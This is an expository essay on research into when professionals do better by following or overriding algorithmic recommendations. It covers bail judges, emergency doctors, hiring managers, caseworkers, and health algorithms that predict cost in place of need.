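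In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25 percent, even though they could not see how it worked. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut the error by 34 percent. So people can learn to use private information well, at least when the researchers have made sure they have some. At work, a manager first has to decide whether the algorithm already accounts for what she knows, and Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment suggests that a list of the algorithm's inputs helps.

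A related problem arises with outliers, cases that don't resemble the data on which developers trained an AI. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, propose that people adjust an AI's predictions by amounts that are too similar in typical and unusual cases, when they should adjust more for outliers. Software can detect an outlier from the data it has. For example, if it has a patient's age, it can detect that he is far younger than the patients it was tested on and warn the doctor. In a broken-leg case, it can't warn her because it doesn't have the relevant fact.

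Developers can also design advice to leave room for what people know. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had people make 25 hiring decisions in a simulated task and varied which algorithm gave them recommendations. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice selectively, so that it changes only the decisions they are unsure about. With this algorithm, they did better than people alone or any of the algorithms alone. An algorithm designed only to be right as often as possible may focus on cases that people would have got right anyway, or lead them away from good decisions based on private information.

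### Testing whether experts know anything extra

A hospital deciding how freely its doctors may override a score would want to know whether the doctors have information that the score lacks. It can't find out by comparing their accuracy with the score's. Alur and colleagues give an example in which an outcome depends equally on two factors, and an algorithm can see only one of them. The expert sees both but notes only whether each is favorable or unfavorable. Her predictions can be much worse than the algorithm's and still contain information that no algorithm could extract from the one factor it sees.

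Their test instead compares the doctor with herself. It pairs patients who are identical on every fact the algorithm uses, then randomly swaps the doctor's decisions within the pairs. Suppose one patient in a pair went home, the other stayed, and only the one who stayed had a serious bleed. Swapping the decisions would turn two right decisions into two wrong ones. If the doctor had only the algorithm's facts to go on, any difference in how she treated paired patients would be chance, and swapping would help as often as it hurt. If swapping usually makes things worse, she was responding to something the algorithm doesn't have.

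Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted a decision to admit as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a decision to send him home as wrong if he died or had to come back within that time. About 42 percent of patients had one of these bad outcomes. The researchers first compared the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score:

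| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Patients without a bad outcome sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made the fewest correct decisions, but counting correct decisions weighs an unnecessary night in the hospital the same as sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously. Compared with the doctors, the rule that admits patients who score above 2 would spare about 110 in every 1,000 patients an unnecessary admission but wrongly send home about 8 more. The doctors' policy is better only if one missed patient is worse than about 13 unnecessary admissions, and many doctors would say it is.

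The test then showed that the doctors knew something beyond the inputs. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. If the doctors had been guessing, a split this uneven would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. Swapping made no difference in the remaining pairs, often because the doctors had admitted both patients.

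So these doctors were less accurate than a scoring sheet even though they had information it lacked. Replacing them with the sheet would lose that information, but letting them overrule it freely would preserve their excess caution. Alur and colleagues treat such information as necessary but not sufficient for a person and an algorithm to do better together than either does alone.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the test doesn't allow for the possibility that admission itself affects the outcome. A patient in the hospital may get an urgent procedure that he wouldn't have had at home, which would make the decision to admit him look well informed. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see whether discharged patients came back. Second, the test shows only that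 the doctors used something beyond the nine facts in the score. Some of that information, such as a lab result or a list of medicines, may already have been in the hospital's computers, where a better algorithm could find it.

### Whether language models shrink private information

Meehl's formula couldn't take the broken leg into account because an equation accepts only the inputs its builders chose. A large language model accepts any fact that someone puts into words. It doesn't need records of many professors with broken legs, since its training text contains plenty about how a broken leg affects a person's plans for the evening. Alur and colleagues, like Donahue and colleagues, use a doctor's conversation with a patient as an example of information that an algorithm lacks. If a hospital records that conversation and a language model reads the transcript, the model can also take into account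 the blood thinners that the patient mentions.

Improving the tool can turn a good override habit into a bad one, because there are fewer exceptions to find. Suppose a new tool handles three quarters of the former exceptions correctly, leaving 5 true exceptions in 1,000 cases instead of 20. The careful person from the earlier example still spots 90 percent of them and mistakes only 1 percent of ordinary cases for exceptions. She now overrides the tool on 4 or 5 true exceptions and about 10 ordinary cases. Only 31 percent of her overrides are true exceptions, which is below the 43 percent threshold, so she does worse than the tool alone.

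Some private information will never reach the algorithm because nobody records it. A transcript doesn't show that the patient is pale, and people tell a doctor they trust things that they wouldn't say with a microphone on. Even when a fact is recorded, a model may not use it well. It may find in a long record that the patient takes blood thinners and still give that too little weight.

Language models also make it harder for a person to know which facts the algorithm has missed. A doctor can read the nine items on a scoring sheet and see that blood thinners aren't among them. If a model has read the whole record, she can't easily tell whether its estimate already accounts for them. She may count them twice, or wrongly assume that the model has counted them. One way to check is to run the model with and without the fact and see whether the estimate changes.

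She may also come to know less herself. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, point out that nobody can generally guarantee that a language model's summary of a case contains only true facts. They prefer an algorithm that picks out facts from the record, which the reader can verify and combine with what she knows. In their simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same ones for every home. The simulated reader also did better with ten chosen facts than with all 43. No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether real readers would add anything of their own.

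Research on how much private information remains is still indirect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI's help. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gains from dividing the work. People gave confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information and less because they underrated the AI. One would expect these results in a task where most of the evidence is public and people know little that the AI doesn't. A doctor at a bedside may have more private information, so the results may not apply to her.

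Language models might also help collect private information. Guo and Spiess describe 2026 work in which researchers trained a language model to extract the parts of a supervisor's knowledge of a situation that would add to an existing system's recommendation. Such a tool would ask the doctor for facts the algorithm lacks before she decides whether to overrule it.

None of these studies measures how much doctors know beyond what a language model can learn from the notes, but the swapping test could. Alur and colleagues point out that their method also works if researchers match patients on an algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. A hospital could pair patients to whom the model gives the same risk and check whether swapping the doctors' decisions still adds errors far more often than it removes them. If swapping added and removed errors about equally often, most of what the doctors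 knew would have been in the notes, and they would have much less reason to override the model.

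## What happens when professionals override algorithms

Researchers have used records from courts, employers and retailers to test whether overriding algorithms' recommendations improved outcomes. On average, the overrides usually made outcomes worse. But an average combines overrides made for very different reasons, and nobody observes how a case would have turned out if the person had followed the algorithm. The implications for a particular judge or manager depend on how well the researchers dealt with these two problems.

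### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial. Angelova and colleagues call either event pretrial misconduct.

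For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm calculates them from facts such as the defendant's age, his criminal record, the current charges and whether he is already on parole or probation. It recommends detention if the score for a new arrest is 6, and release otherwise. The report also contains facts that the algorithm doesn't use, including his address, a detailed description of the charges and, in about a tenth of cases, an officer's note of an aggravating circumstance. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason, and they often do:

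| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | How often judges overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

A judge may agree with the algorithm about a defendant's risk and still override it because she is willing to accept more risk than its designers were. High-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than low-risk defendants released in line with it. A judge who accepted every score but wanted to release more people would also produce such a gap, so it doesn't show that the judges misjudged anyone's risk.

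Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 83 percent of her defendants, the average, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 83 percent with the lowest risk scores. In this comparison, a judge who differs from the designers only in how many people she wants to release gets the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. She does better or worse only if she ranks defendants differently.

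At the same release rates, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an estimate) of about 6 percentage points. The estimate is still 90 percent in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. It is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of overrides were wrong.

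Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 83 of 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten people the algorithm would detain and detains ten it would release. If three of the ten she releases commit misconduct, and only one of the ten she detains would have, her choices lead to two extra cases among 83 released defendants. Her misconduct rate is then 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, which is the average gap in the study. But seven of the ten people she released against the algorithm's ranking commit no misconduct, and because of selective feedback she never learns that nine of the ten she detained would also have committed none.

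### Outcomes nobody observed

Selective feedback is also a problem for the researchers, because they don't know what the detained defendants would have done. Among the 83 percent of defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. The rate for all defendants would be 13.2 percent if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 30.2 percent if all of them would have. When Angelova and colleagues made only such best-case and worst-case assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

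Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range of possible misconduct rates for the algorithm using how the court assigns cases. Defendants go to whichever judge is on shift, so different judges see similar defendants, but some judges release many more than others. Among defendants with low risk scores, some judges release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rates in their cases are close to the rate if all such defendants were released. For these defendants, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for each cutoff on the risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

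This assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the last data points. To test how much that assumption mattered, Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the few remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

They also report that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, but this claim is less secure, with a standard error of 14 points. The line puts the misconduct rate for all defendants at 14.7 percent, which is lower than the 15.9 percent among those whom the judges released. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent has a standard error of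 one point. If the true rate is 15.7 percent, about 15 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges did about as well as chance.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that if judges kept their existing release rates but followed the algorithm instead of overriding it, they would prevent about 300 offenses a year, worth $2.8 million. Alternatively, the court could release all defendants without raising the misconduct rate among those released. This would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain about $58 million in earnings and benefits. The second sum is about twenty times as large, but it relies on the less certain estimate of how the detained defendants would have behaved.

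Employers have a similar problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers also had interviews and résumés, and could hire whomever they preferred. The data covered 445 managers, who hired 91,000 of 400,000 applicants after the test was introduced.

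Turnover is expensive in these jobs because new employees spend their first weeks in paid training and the median worker leaves after 99 days. The researchers therefore judged the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Introducing the test also increased how long new hires stayed.

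Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant while passing over one with a better test rating (green was best, then yellow, then red). They couldn't compare the hired person with the rejected one, so they compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for applicants' test scores. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those workers should have been better.

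The data didn't include job offers, which weakens the comparison. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager hires a yellow one, it looks like an exception. A call center with low pay might lose green applicants to other employers and also lose its workers quickly, which would make its manager's judgment look bad. Hoffman and colleagues used further analyses to limit this problem, but managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions. Their result also concerns the number of exceptions, so a manager who makes only a few may still choose them well.

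### Goals left out of the measure

An override can look like a mistake when researchers measure a different outcome from the one the person was trying to achieve. A manager who expects an applicant to work faster than the others might hire him even if he is likely to leave the job early. Hoffman and colleagues checked this with data on output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the hired workers. They found no evidence that managers who overrode the algorithm more often got more productive workers.

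Bail judges might worry more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the defendants a judge releases could have a high overall misconduct rate but a low rate of the misconduct she cares about most. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

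A willingness to accept more misconduct in return for racial equality doesn't explain why some judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in their release decisions, comparing white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

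These checks are convincing partly because bail law allows only one goal. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method would be harder to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately pursue several goals. Even bail judges respond to pressures unrelated to a defendant's risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges presumably knew as much about each defendant before the election as after it, so private information can't explain the change in how often they overrode the algorithm.

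In social services, the official goal and the measured goal often conflict. Suppose two families need the one open place in transitional housing. The first family has a 60 percent chance of becoming homeless again without the place and a 50 percent chance with it. For the second family, the chances are 40 and 15 percent. A rule that puts the neediest first gives the place to the first family. A caseworker who overrides the rule and chooses the second family prevents, on average, two and a half times as many returns to homelessness. Whether she made a mistake depends on whether the program should serve the neediest families or prevent the most homelessness.

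Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, looked for choices like this in records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014. Caseworkers had no formula to follow, so the researchers trained a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict where caseworkers would send each household. One of its rules assigned transitional housing to households with a male head who earned no more than $666.50 and either was younger than 23 or had called the hotline before. The researchers counted a decision as discretionary if it differed from the tree's prediction.

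Most of these departures involved less vulnerable households. Households that caseworkers moved up from an emergency shelter to transitional housing gained more than randomly chosen households would have, while those they moved down didn't lose more than randomly chosen ones. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the caseworkers were using their knowledge and experience to help people.

The records also suggest that the caseworkers followed regular patterns in facts already in the database, which a better algorithm could learn. A more complex model using the same facts predicted their decisions much better than the short tree did, with an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the tree. The gains are also a model's predictions, since nobody saw how a household would have done in the other kind of housing. The study is therefore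 evidence that a very simple rule leaves out useful facts, and weaker evidence that the caseworkers knew anything the database didn't.

People who use an algorithm may also openly disagree with its goal. Pokharel and colleagues describe interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) with child welfare workers who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The workers often thought the tool's predictions didn't match what they were trying to achieve, and they used their knowledge of individual cases to make up for its limitations. Pressure from their organization sometimes led them to follow the tool against their better judgment, and an employer that only counted overrides would have seen those decisions as successes.

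### Saving overrides for later

Some people leave a small mistake uncorrected because they can't override the algorithm every time. For example, transitional housing may have few places, or a supervisor may question a caseworker who makes too many exceptions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model someone with a limited number of overrides over a fixed period. They find that she should override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for a later case.

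Suppose a caseworker can make one exception to a rule in two days. On half of all days an exception gains nothing, and on the other half it gains 6 points on average. Saving it for tomorrow is therefore worth 3 points, so she should use it today only for a gain of more than 3. If every useful exception gains exactly 6 points, she should use it at the first opportunity. But if nine in ten gain 2 points and one in ten gains 42, the average is still 6, and she should pass up a gain of 2 today. A researcher who saw her follow the rule that day might call it over-reliance, although saving the exception was the better choice.

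Pokharel and colleagues compared this model with records from the same St. Louis system, again treating departures from a short decision tree as overrides. Caseworkers were more likely to override the tree in favor of whichever service had room. For each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would hold another household back from it were about 5 percent lower. The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

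The figures fit the idea that caseworkers ration their exceptions, but any caseworker who responds to scarcity would produce much the same pattern. Pokharel and colleagues also note that people who have waited through a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which would give caseworkers more reasons to depart from the usual decision. The analysis didn't follow what happened to the households, so we can't tell from it whether the overrides helped.

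### The skilled minority

Bail judges did worse than the algorithm on average, but 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues corrected that estimate for chance, since some judges in any group of 62 would do better by luck. They also compared the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases. After allowing for noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' results in the two halves, so the differences between judges lasted.

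A court would still have trouble identifying the skilled judges. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. With that many releases, chance alone would typically move a judge's misconduct rate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, while the average gap between the judges and the algorithm was 2.4 points. Judges' experience, race, sex and political party don't help to identify the skilled ones either. Only a career in law enforcement made a significant difference, with former police officers about 25 points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

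More skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate is no guide to her skill either. Angelova and colleagues concluded that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacks. To test this, they built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. Such a model reproduces how a judge usually treats those facts and leaves out everything else that influenced her. The more skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other influences improved their judgment. Those influences were mostly noise for the less skilled judges, who did worse than the model of theirs.

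Some of that noise came from the less skilled judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. These judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. That arrest reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and misconduct rates did not detectably change. In a survey about setting money bail, the less skilled judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

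These comparisons are less informative about the best judges than they seem. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the less skilled group if there was at least a 90 percent chance that she did worse than the algorithm, and in the more skilled group otherwise. A judge with an 80 percent chance of doing worse therefore counts as more skilled. The results show how the weakest judges differ from the others, but some of the others would probably also do better by following the algorithm.

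A judge who has read the study should start by assuming that she is probably one of the 90 percent, with odds of 9 to 1 that her overrides do harm. Suppose she reviews her record and finds results that are four times as likely for a judge who beats the algorithm as for one who doesn't. The odds are still more than 2 to 1 against her. If she keeps relying on her own ranking of defendants without better evidence than this, she is making an error by the standard of premise 3. A judge who didn't know about the study had less reason to doubt herself, because she never saw how the defendants she wrongly detained would have behaved if released.

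Studies of doctors also suggest that people differ in how well they judge when to depart from rules. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't suit them, or they may be too confident about their own health. We can't tell which from the rate of departures alone.

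### Which overrides tend to help

Some overrides are useful because the algorithm is weak on a particular kind of case. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They lowered it for products whose sales were stable or falling but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

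A likely reason is that a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product. A merchant may know, before it shows up in sales, that a popular car model is reaching the age when its parts wear out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history already reflects most of what she knows, so her adjustments mainly add noise. If the pattern holds, the retailer would do best to let merchants override the tool only for growing products.

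Overrides can also help when the algorithm malfunctions. At a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, a software fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show call workers wrong scores for some cases. Their decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after the hotline introduced it, but the workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They could do this without any information the algorithm lacked, because someone who knows a family's history can see that a score is too low. This result shows that the workers noticed errors, but not that their decisions were better for the children.

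Professionals who talk at length with the people they serve also have a better chance of learning something the algorithm doesn't know. In a randomized trial at Georgia State University, a small team of advisers met regularly with students, using software that flagged those at risk of failing. One student told an adviser that a medical condition prevented her from walking far, which no prediction from grades would have suggested, and they planned a schedule with classrooms close together.

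Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs that such knowledge affected the advisers' actions. They adapted the test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors, swapping the advisers' actions between students with nearly identical administrative records. Of 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counseling, five passed the test. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions (67 percent), a share that Schechtman and colleagues describe as potentially "expertly targeted".

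The true share could be much lower, because the figure counts every action of a kind that passed, including any that an adviser chose badly. Passing is also necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Three of the five kinds of action were associated with worse results. Advisers may have spotted students in trouble and helped them, but the test result would be the same if their advice had done harm. A fourth, recommending a schedule, was associated with students returning the next term, perhaps because students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for one. The advisers' notes show that they considered money problems and personal circumstances, which makes the favorable interpretation more plausible.

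The test also gave the algorithm very little information. Schechtman and colleagues didn't have the software's predictions, so they matched students on the semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as high school grades. An adviser who looked up last term's grades would have been using information the matching left out, although any reasonable warning system could include it. Without the predictions, the researchers couldn't observe whether an adviser was overriding the software or agreeing with it.

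At Georgia State, the graduation rate after six years was 7 percentage points higher among students with these advisers than among students with ordinary advising. But the trial tested the program as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the advisers' judgment rather than the software or the extra meetings. Georgia State was also the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant positive effects.

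A field experiment in Peru tested more directly what an organization loses by taking discretion away from managers. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency to receive their lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, perhaps because the managers knew which analysts were good at which cases. In the same experiment, a simple tool that suggested a completion date for a case, without changing how cases were assigned, raised that share by about 4 points.

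These cases differ from the bail court partly because the professionals had more access to facts outside the data. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues likewise benefited from contextual information that the AI lacked. The bail judges had a few facts that the algorithm didn't use, but little chance to learn anything that was not on paper. They generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

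But access to extra information is not enough. The hiring managers had interviewed applicants, yet those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. An interview gives a manager information the test doesn't, but much of it may have nothing to do with how long someone will stay in a call center. The less skilled judges had the same reports as the more skilled ones but gave weight to the wrong parts. An override is more likely to help if the person can name the fact behind it and has some evidence, beyond her own impression, that this fact predicts the outcome.

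It is easier to check whether overrides help in one kind of case than whether they help when one person makes them, because many people's decisions can be pooled. A retailer can pool all its merchants' decisions about new products, and a court can pool the cases of all defendants whom judges released because they had a place in a drug treatment program. A single judge's 500 releases are too few to separate skill from luck, but the 62 judges together released more than 31,000 people. If one recorded reason for overriding the algorithm turned out to be reliable, the court could let every judge use it, including those whose other overrides do harm.

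## Algorithms that pursue someone else's goal

The people who build an algorithm decide which outcomes count as good, and premise 4 holds only if they choose the outcomes the user wants. Sometimes they can't measure what she wants, so they train the algorithm to predict a proxy for it. Sometimes they choose a goal that she rejects. And sometimes the firm that supplies the algorithm has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when she makes a worse choice for herself. In all these cases, the algorithm can be excellent at its own task, so good evidence for premise 1 doesn't settle whether she should follow the algorithm.

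### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They choose many of these patients with commercial algorithms, which by industry estimates score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these products at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. For its program, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

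The program is for the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of the health system keep some sick people from getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for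 the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The local tests that protect hospitals from bad tools could easily have missed this problem. If the hospital had compared the predictions with its own spending records, the algorithm would have passed. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They looked at the patients whom each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent:

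| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

No row is best on every measure. The program is partly meant to save money, so a manager who cares mainly about spending might defend the first row, while someone who wants to reach the sickest patients should prefer the last. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new version reduced that difference to 7,758.

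More information doesn't necessarily improve an algorithm that predicts the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine the effect of the choice of risk factors. If people who live far from a clinic see doctors less often but are just as ill, adding distance to the algorithm would make its cost predictions more accurate but its ranking of need worse.

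The doctors could have corrected some of the bias, since they saw information from each patient's records before deciding whom to enroll. But 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than random picks, accounting for 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4 percent for the random group. Eligibility rules affected enrollment too, and doctors may have chosen patients who seemed likely to benefit, which these counts don't measure. Still, there is little sign that the doctors noticed what was wrong with the score. Distrusting every score a little more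 wouldn't have helped, because they needed to move Black patients up relative to white ones.

### Goals the user rejects

A user who disagrees with an algorithm's goal may still have good reason to trust its predictions. Suppose an algorithm estimates the chance that a patient has a dangerous illness, and its designers think missing the illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. They should have it recommend an operation whenever the chance is above 20 percent. A patient who dreads surgery might think the two mistakes equally bad, and for her the right threshold is 50 percent.

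Suppose 100 patients receive the recommendation, and 70 have a 30 percent chance of being ill while 30 have an 80 percent chance. Their average chance is 45 percent, so if the hospital reports only the recommendation, a patient with this attitude to surgery should refuse. If all 100 share her attitude and refuse, 45 will miss an operation they needed. If the hospital also reports the probabilities, the 30 patients at high risk will accept. Six of them won't have needed the operation, and 21 patients at lower risk will miss one they did need, for a total of 27 mistakes. An experimenter who saw only the refusals might call this algorithm aversion, although the patients believed every probability the algorithm gave them.

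Patients may reject an algorithm's goal on their own behalf, but officials have less freedom to do so. A judge who thinks a bail algorithm detains too many people may be right, but in a democracy the legislature sets the goals of bail, and she can't simply substitute her own. Officials may also have a less respectable reason for saying that an algorithm has the wrong goal, which is that it has taken over some of their power. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a risk assessment whose potential harms and benefits both shrank because judges systematically departed from its recommendations. It also cites fieldwork by Sarah Brayne with Los Angeles police officers and by Angèle Christin with prosecutors and judges, who reported feeling threatened by such new technologies.

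### How bias changes the weight advice deserves

If an algorithm's advice is consistently too high or too low, the weight it deserves depends on whether the user knows by how much. Suppose the shop manager's errors have a spread of 25 coats, the formula's errors have a spread of 20, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. By the weighting formula, the algorithm's forecast deserves a weight of 625/(625 + 400), or 0.61. Now suppose the supplier of the coats also supplies the algorithm, and has set it to add 30 coats to every forecast. If the manager knows this, she can subtract 30 from each forecast and give the result the same weight of 0.61.

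More realistically, she may think the formula adds about 30 coats, give or take 15. She should still subtract 30, but her uncertainty about the bias adds 15², or 225, to the formula's squared error. The formula's weight therefore falls to 625/(625 + 400 + 225), or 0.50.

| What the manager does | Spread of her final error |
|---|---|
| Ignores the formula | 25.0 |
| Subtracts 30, gives the result a weight of 0.50 | 17.7 |
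| Subtracts 30, gives the result a weight of 0.61 | 18.1 |
| Subtracts nothing, gives the forecast a weight of 0.61 | 25.7 |

As before, a slightly wrong weight hardly hurts her, but if she doesn't correct for the direction of the bias, she does worse than if she had no formula. A rough estimate of how much the supplier inflates its forecasts is therefore much more useful to her than vague suspicion.

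She can also learn the bias, because it is the same every time, unlike an ordinary error. After comparing 16 forecasts with actual sales, she would know the bias to within about 5 coats, and the formula's weight would rise back to 0.60. This works only if the supplier doesn't change the bias and the records show what she cares about. A hospital that has only cost records, for example, can't learn how far a cost prediction is from need.

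### Why biased advisers can't be precise

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a human adviser who chooses his words strategically. The adviser is a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action affects both of them. Economists call this cheap talk, because the message itself doesn't affect either party's payoff and commits nobody to anything.

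Suppose an investor wants to know what share of her savings to put into a fund. The best share for her is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows it, but because of his commission he always wants her to invest 0.1 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and the share that person prefers.

If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 0.1 to the truth. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on. She therefore can't rely on an exact number, but she can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose he says only whether the best share is below or above 0.3. She then invests the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the truth is exactly 0.3, he would like her to invest 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't care which message he sends. He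 prefers "below" when the truth is lower and "above" when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him.

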